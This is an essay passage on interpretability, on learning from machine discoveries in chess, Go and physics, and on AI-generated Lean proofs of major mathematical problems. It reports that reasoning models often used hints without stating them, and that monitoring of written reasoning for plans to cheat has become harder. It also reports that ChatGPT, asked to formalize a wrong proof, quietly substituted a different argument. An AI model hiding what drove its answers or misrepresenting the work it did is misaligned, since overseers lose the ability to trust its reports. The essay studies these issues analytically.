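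The diagrams described a substitute for the model and could be wrong about the original, so the researchers checked them by changing the original model's internal activity. In another prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". So they understood this step well enough to predict how changing part of it would affect the output.

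Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, and most were short, so the figure doesn't measure how much of everything the model can do is understood. Even the successful diagrams leave out much of the computation, and a person needed hours to make sense of one. The other three quarters remain unexplained, but the researchers give no reason to think they are inexplicable. The substitute model may have missed something, or the diagram may have been too tangled to read. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same model, explains how it determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a curve, which a list of separate features describes only clumsily.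 Looking for a different kind of structure therefore clarified some of what the first method had failed to explain.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A model's explanation of how it did something can be wrong. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts it learned from, but the diagram shows no such process. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. Researchers have since made a separate study of the gap between what a model represents and what it can put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues returned to it in July 2026 with work on "verbalizable" representations.

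Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be more informative than an explanation given afterwards, because the model may need it to reach the answer. If a problem has too many steps for one pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Developers can monitor the text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

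A model's written reasoning may still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint had evidently changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these figures don't measure how complete the written reasoning is when the problem is hard.

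Monitoring may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, which a company has little to gain by saying about its own product. People who read the text are therefore less likely to catch what they are looking for, but this doesn't mean that the model's thoughts have become too deep for them. A model might write less because it can do more steps in one pass, or it might write in a compressed style that readers find hard to follow, and developers could influence either through training. Researchers can still examine the network's internal activity, though they can explain much less of it than they can read of the text.

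### Understanding the recipe

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, argue that researchers should try to understand a network through the code that produces it, meaning its architecture, objective and learning rule, because this is far easier than understanding it through its trained weights. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but after training it has millions of weights, which encode what it has learned about many kinds of object. They suggest that brains, too, may be easier to understand through how they develop and learn, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to this.

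Knowing how a network was built and trained answers some questions better than a diagram of its features could. Delavari and colleagues trained one copy of their retinal network after randomly shuffling the labels "male" and "female". Its AUC on new photographs was 0.48 on one collection and 0.42 on the other, no better than chance. So we know that the original network relied on a real connection between the photographs and the patients' sex, and we could expect a similar recipe to work on other traits that leave a trace in the eye. Knowing the recipe often also lets someone predict how more data or a different objective would affect the result. The clinicians on Korot's team lacked some of this knowledge, because the automated service didn't show them which architecture it had chosen.

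But knowing the recipe doesn't tell us whether a network's diagnosis would change if a patient's blood vessels were thicker or her X-ray had come from another hospital. Biologists had a good theory of natural selection long before they knew how the retina turns light into nerve signals, and they had to study retinas to find out. Lillicrap and Kording may well be right that the recipe is the most compact thing we can understand about a network. But a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis also needs to know about the weights, or at least about the few facts that could have reversed that diagnosis.

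## Can people learn what machines discover?

Ophthalmologists could learn to tell men's retinas from women's because researchers had first reduced part of a network's ability to a few features to look for. Chess players have been trying to learn from machines for much longer. Computers have played some positions perfectly for more than forty years, but players have found it surprisingly hard to turn perfect play into advice.

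### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame database lists every possible position with a few particular pieces on the board, such as king and queen against king and rook. For each position it gives the result if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves this takes. A computer builds the database backwards from finished games:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with each side to move.
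2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

The round in which the computer marks a position shows how far away the mate is. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer builds the smaller databases first.

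A simpler game shows that such a table can leave out the reason a move works. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Piles of 1 and 2 are wins for the player to move, who can take all the stones. A pile of 3 is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Piles of 4 and 5 are wins, and 6 is a loss. Someone with a table of every pile up to a million could play perfectly without knowing why any move works. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three, because whatever the opponent takes, you can bring the total for the two turns to three and leave another multiple of three. If the rules allowed up to three stones per turn, the same reasoning would tell you to leave multiples of four. A chess database contains no explanation like this, and many endings may not have one.

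Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built a database for the chess ending of queen against rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey in the early 1980s said winning with the queen was easy, then repeatedly failed to beat the computer's defence. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet money that he could do it. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne failed to win within that limit from a position that could be won in 31 moves using the database. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

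The database selected whichever move would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent, regardless of how difficult that move was for a person to answer. People make larger errors in this ending against a program that uses the same database to choose moves they will find difficult.

The Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman got more help from a database. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, he and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to two bishops against a knight, an ending that players had generally considered a draw until a computer showed that the bishops usually win. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. He didn't need to play perfectly, since Speelman couldn't defend perfectly either. According to the article, databases had otherwise hardly affected how grandmasters played.

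### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, argued that people learn so little from such machines because the machines rely on more memory or calculation than a person can manage. An endgame database looks up every answer in memory, while a simple search program stores little more than the rules and calculates millions of positions. Michie used the term "human window" for the range in between, where a person can learn the knowledge a program uses and follow its calculations.

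Suppose a white pawn is running to the far end of the board to become a queen, and the white king is too far away to matter. A database for king and pawn against king has up to 196,608 entries, counting mirror images once, and a search program would play out the race move by move. A chess player only needs to count the black king's distance from the square where the pawn will become a queen. A king moves one square in any direction, so this distance is the number of columns or rows between them, whichever is larger. If the pawn needs four moves and it is White's turn, the black king can catch it from up to four squares away, provided nothing is in its path. This rule covers thousands of the database's entries, and it is inside the human window because a person can remember it and apply it in their head.

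Michie wanted computers to produce knowledge in this form. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) studied how to automate the development of concepts from examples, with chess endgames among its subjects. Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* notes that learning programs that did well on practical tasks had failed on fairly simple chess problems. One such problem was to recognize illegal positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king when it is White's turn. There are 64³, or 262,144, ways to place the three pieces, but a person can describe the illegal positions in one sentence: a position is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are next to each other, or the rook already attacks the black king. So a short rule can exist for a large table even when a computer has trouble finding it.

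The human window is also wider for someone with a pencil and a week to study than for a player with two minutes left on the clock. A rule that is useless during a game might still let a player understand the endgame when she studies it.

### What Nunn could put into words

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, did by hand what Michie hoped to automate. In the 1990s he used databases to write three books on endings. The first covers only rook and pawn against rook and runs to more than 300 pages.

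Nunn paid special attention to positions where only one move keeps the win or the draw, because a player who doesn't know the right idea will go wrong there. He explained many of these moves in ordinary chess terms, such as keeping the enemy king away from the pawn or giving check from far enough away. This resembles rewriting a machine's proof for human readers. He also corrected mistakes that earlier authors had repeated for decades.

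Nunn's 300-page book is far shorter than a database for rook and pawn against rook, which has up to about 800 million entries. It is still a lot to learn about an ending with five pieces, and a reader who knows the whole book won't play the ending perfectly. Nunn put much of what players need into words, but he had to be a grandmaster to do it, and he didn't produce a complete set of rules.

Some chess endings look much harder for people to learn. The longest seven-piece win takes 549 moves, and strong players can't see any progress for long stretches of it. This is one of the best candidates for a machine discovery that people can check but not understand. However, such endings almost never occur in real games, so few people have had a reason to spend years studying one as Nunn might have done.

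### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Researchers can learn more from AlphaZero's network than from a database, because some of the network's internal numbers may correspond to ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it was trained without human games. Grandmasters already know these concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack.

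They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's output by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They used two layers in which AlphaZero's games showed more variety than grandmasters' games. In one, the patterns from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

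The search for a concept began with a position where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% in a match, so the disagreement probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training. AlphaZero's search supplied its chosen line of play and some inferior lines. A computer then looked for the weights with the smallest total size that scored the chosen line above the others at every step. Minimizing the total tends to set most of the weights to zero. If the plan was to avoid something, the chosen line had to score below the others instead.

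The real layers had 16,384 units each, but suppose a layer had only three. Along the preferred line, their outputs are 4, 1, 7 at the first step and 5, 2, 6 at the second. Along a poor line, they are 2, 1, 7 and then 2, 3, 6. Only the first unit is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so the weights 1, 0, 0 are enough to distinguish the two lines, and the concept is whatever that unit responds to.

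Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to a single position, so the team used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The team trained the early version on some of these examples, tested it on others, and compared its progress with what it learned from random AlphaZero positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

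The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, and 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

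The novelty filter can show that an idea is rare in human games, but not that people would find it hard to understand. Players may never have thought of it, or they may avoid it because one mistake in the follow-up would lose the game.

### Four grandmasters go back to school

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

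| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52, or 25%, to 24 out of 51, or 47%.

In one puzzle from the first round, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal. This provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive the bishop away, and the bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are together worth six points in chess books, against the queen's nine. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, and White would otherwise be losing.

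That is a proper explanation of the plan because it covers what would change if the position did. The concept behind the plan is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what its puzzles have in common, and they describe the concept only loosely. Still, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none out of four puzzles to two out of four. He seems to have learned something from the examples that nobody could put into words, much as apprentices do. The test measured whether the players found the moves, so it is better evidence that they learned a skill than that they could explain it.

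The evidence is also thin. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the lessons had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the smallest standard error consistent with those rises and falls is about 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest.

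Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from an easier second set, although the team assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The solutions might also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The team mentions this possibility but thinks world champions, who look for strange moves all the time, are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version, includes a concept that one of the grandmasters failed to learn.

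### Go after AlphaGo

Players of the board game Go have provided a much larger but less controlled test. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more new moves, and these became associated with better decisions.

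The study can't show that the programs caused all of this, because other things changed for Go players over the same years. It is also unclear how much the players understood. A professional can memorize a program's opening moves and play them without knowing why they are good. But memorized moves stop helping once the opponent plays an unexpected move, so it would be useful to look only at moves in positions that had never occurred before. If those had improved as much as the opening moves, imitation would be a poor explanation.

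### Detectors with two lasers

Physicists have learned more explicitly from a machine's designs. A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time that stretches distances in one direction while squeezing them in another. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one, splits a laser beam, sends the two halves along 4-kilometre arms at right angles, and brings them back together. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which alters the light at the output.

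*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimize one at a time. The team instead used a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the computer could move between layouts by gradually changing numbers such as a mirror's transparency. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers. The search ran a version of gradient descent from thousands of starting settings and used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

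It found 50 layouts that were more sensitive in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the team had tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for the same task. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best layout was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could therefore sense these collisions 4.1 times as far away, covering 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space and detecting that many times more collisions.

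Krenn and colleagues then worked out how several of the best designs worked. The search program had made this easier by removing components that did not affect sensitivity. Most of the designs they examined shared an unusual arrangement, in which two lasers feed the arms separately and a beamsplitter sits at the corner where the arms meet. Light leaves this corner through two exits. When the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs at the two exits, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. If a mirror closes one exit, the laser light cancels at the other and the signals add up.

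One design does this, using two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Two others leave both exits open and use the laser light there to amplify the signal. A physicist who understands the trick can invent more variations, which she couldn't do with only a list of 187 settings.

The designs were easier to explain than Thompson's circuit because his search could exploit any property of the chip, known or unknown, whereas this search could use only the physics that people had already put into the simulator. Krenn and colleagues analysed only some of the 50 designs in this way, so we can't infer from their success how many of the others have equally neat explanations.

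### Did people learn only the teachable part?

In each of these cases, somebody selected what people would learn. Nunn wrote about the patterns he could put into words, Go players are free to ignore moves they can't follow up, and Schut's team discarded nearly all of its concepts before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. The cases therefore don't show that enough teaching would close the gap between people and machines. Perhaps people learned the part that suited human minds, and the rest is out of reach.

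The 97.6% of concepts that failed the teachability test are poor evidence of what people can learn, because the test taught them to a neural network, and people might be able to learn different concepts. Some of the rejected concepts may also have been useless, or too specific to teach anyone. The method looked only for concepts that a weighted sum could represent, so it would have missed any that take a more complicated form.

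Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which account for more of its strength. This suggests that the network's best play depends on something other than the concepts people already have. But the concepts that the four grandmasters partly learned were apparently also new to people, so this result doesn't show that people couldn't learn what is in the deeper layers.

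To find out which reading is right, an experimenter would have to stop choosing concepts because they are teachable. She could draw a random sample of the concepts AlphaZero relies on and measure the importance of each by suppressing it and seeing how much worse AlphaZero plays. Then she could randomly assign players to study either examples of a concept or equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to it. Both groups would then try new puzzles, including some where a small change to the position makes the concept fail. Players who had only learned to expect surprising moves would get those wrong.

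Suppose the first group solved 47% of the puzzles and the second solved 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she would need about 260 answers from each group, or 22 players answering 12 puzzles each. In practice she would need more, because answers from the same player aren't independent. There are too few world champions to fill both groups, so most of the players would be ordinary grandmasters, who might need a different kind of teaching.

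The lessons should also go on for months. If teaching closes the gap, players should keep learning more of the sample, including the concepts that matter most to AlphaZero's strength. If earlier researchers had picked out only the teachable part, progress should level off with many of the most important concepts still unlearned. Deutsch, who thinks people can learn anything that has an explanation, could still blame the teaching for that plateau, but this would be harder to believe if the players had been free to try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, as Schut and colleagues suggest.

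## Is it enough to check a result that nobody understands?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play saw only concepts that had passed a test of whether they could be taught. Mathematicians had no such filter in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers checked both proofs, and mathematicians largely accepted the results before anybody could explain them properly. Such a check may be enough for people who only want to use a theorem, but it helps less if they want to build on the ideas behind it. A machine's plans for the world outside mathematics may come with no such check.

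### Maps and coloured numbers

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that, for each arrangement, a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole map, so no such map can exist. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem means accepting a kind of experiment as part of a proof.

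A later and more extreme example involves Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. They reduced these to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days, producing a 200-terabyte proof. People understand the method completely, but nobody can explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the cases.

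Mathematicians got used to such proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says they adapted to earlier technology by moving their standard of proof towards that of the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as well as arguments. But for both of these proofs, people had devised the argument and could explain why checking the cases would settle the question. In 2026, AI systems also devised much of the argument.

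### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. The most popular one is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that other software works as intended.

Suppose a woman wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines a number n as even if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k. Her proof then goes:

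1. Take two even numbers, a and b. By the definition, a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k.
2. So a + b = 2j + 2k.
3. By the distributive law, 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
4. So j + k is the whole number that the definition requires, and a + b is even.

Lean's kernel, which does the checking, compares each step with the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems it has already checked. If she had written 2(j × k) in step 3, the kernel would have rejected it, because the distributive law doesn't give that result. The kernel works the same way whether a proof has four lines or several million, and no matter who wrote it. An AI model can try thousands of faulty arguments, and the kernel will reject them all.

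The kernel itself could contain a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If the woman had carelessly defined n as even when n = k for some whole number k, every number would count as even. Lean would accept her theorem, which would be true but useless. Other mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0 unless the user asks for a different kind of number. The rule (a − b) + b = a looks correct but is then false, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 instead of 3.

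People can also cheat. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* mention two complaints about suspicious proofs: the author has changed the theorem's statement, or has assumed extra axioms. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean proof written by an AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
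2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person, who has to understand only the mathematics in the statement. The statement may be a few lines long even when the proof is enormous.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

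The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move by applying Newton's second law to every point of the fluid. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The answer isn't obvious, because a fluid's internal friction tends to smooth out its motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

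OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that a smooth force can make a fluid's speed become infinite while its total energy stays finite. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because several terms in the equations grow without limit as the vortex speeds up and have to cancel one another very precisely.

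An internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of it at once as agents that could run code and message one another. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

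The agents working on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, pieces of text averaging perhaps three quarters of a word. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 80 careers of 80,000 hours each. But the finished manuscript is only 166 pages long, so its length doesn't explain why people had trouble with it.

The central idea wasn't new either. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's result relied heavily on a method developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that contains a singularity. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but their combined force wasn't smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame this obstacle, so their result was a new step in a programme that some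 mathematicians already understood.

Even so, the manuscript taught them little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that the Lean code had compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". These are mostly complaints about bad writing, and two weeks is a short time to study a difficult proof, so they are weak evidence that the ideas are beyond human understanding.

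Mathematicians still accept the theorem mainly because of the Lean check. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, so the stronger result is still unconfirmed.

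### When Lean checks a different argument

OpenAI released its Lean code as a formal version of the results in the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) shows that Lean accepting the code doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct.

They began with a small example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean, but it returned a proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which showed that the theorem was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

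Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two proofs use different infinite sums, so the difference is not just a copying error. The paper and the code also give different bounds on the effects of pressure, again with different proofs.

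Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the mismatches don't threaten the final theorem, since the code proves it without relying on the written proof. But the mismatches matter to anybody who wants to understand the theorem. A mathematician who works through the 166 pages is studying an argument that Lean hasn't fully checked, and she could spend weeks on a mistake that the code doesn't contain.

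They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to methods that must work in every case, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. These three did so with help from a version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written the code.

### Seventeen million lines

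The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. The sum makes sense only for some values of s, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

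These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates 78,627, 129 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error at any number x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln(x)/(8π). This limit is about 550 at a million. At a trillion it is about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion.

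On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He also claimed the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study, for example, primes ending in 7. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary written proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as probably more than people have ever written.

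The checking went quickly. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of their work on Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen this statement, so they couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the new code proves Mathlib's version. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. On 21 November, the organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced that they had full confidence in it. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a few repeat checks were still running the next day, that the completed ones had found no errors, and that the checks also covered the generalized hypothesis.

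Nobody has explained the proof, however. Alpöge says he chose the general approach by steering Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he hasn't mastered, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's view that no human fully understood the proof yet. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. It couldn't award it before late 2028, because its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

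The proof may be easier for people to understand than the length of its code suggests. Many news reports said that a written version would run to 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. He also admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and said that much of it might be unnecessary. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明* quotes the number theorist Abhishek Saha, who expects that mathematicians could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines. If that is right, more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary, but only one newspaper seems to have reported the cut.

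### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Until recently, mathematicians had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and they could share those ideas for others to use in their own work. A proof also gave people their own reasons to believe the theorem, since in principle anyone could check it instead of taking someone else's word for it.

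De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. According to the usual explanation, such proofs still establish their conclusions because somebody could, in principle, fill in every step and make them formal. Many people therefore treat formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI gives mathematicians a reason to reconsider that ideal.

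Their point about taking someone's word seems weaker than their point about ideas. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a checker on the Riemann code, and a mathematician who distrusts the existing checkers can write her own. She still has to trust her computer, much as someone checking a proof by hand has to trust her own concentration. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Masullo's former supervisor had been reading it for months and found it credible. About eight hours later, Vakil said that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. The draft was unfinished, so this isn't a fair test of human readers, but it does show that an intelligible proof can still be wrong.

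Someone who only wants to use a theorem may not need to understand its proof. For example, Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes depends on the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved. If a proof of the hypothesis were checked and found correct, anyone could rely on the limit without understanding the proof. The same is true of hundreds of other results that assume the hypothesis.

Mathematicians need to understand the ideas in the proof if they want to extend it. They have similar conjectures about much wider families of functions, which the new code doesn't cover. To tell whether the argument would work for those, someone has to know which steps rely on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions and what would happen without them. A mathematician could also ask Claude to try the wider families, but if it succeeded, she might get another few million lines of code and be no better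 able to choose the next question.

### Digesting a proof

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, advises mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about "proof digestion", the work that remains after a computer accepts a proof (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). By this he means exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reaches this view by asking what mathematicians want when they solve problems. Aiming only to solve as many as possible would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. People could still pile up correct proofs that nobody understands, so he adds that authors must explain them clearly. Other mathematicians must then accept a result and use it in their own work. Finally, the result must enter the standard theory of its field, in textbooks that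 give "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable. He warns of "proof indigestion" if AI speeds up the early stages and people can't keep up with the later ones.

Tao doesn't think that better prose from AI would solve the problem. A person who has struggled with a proof usually leaves signs that show readers where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. A very polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao was very frustrated by the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

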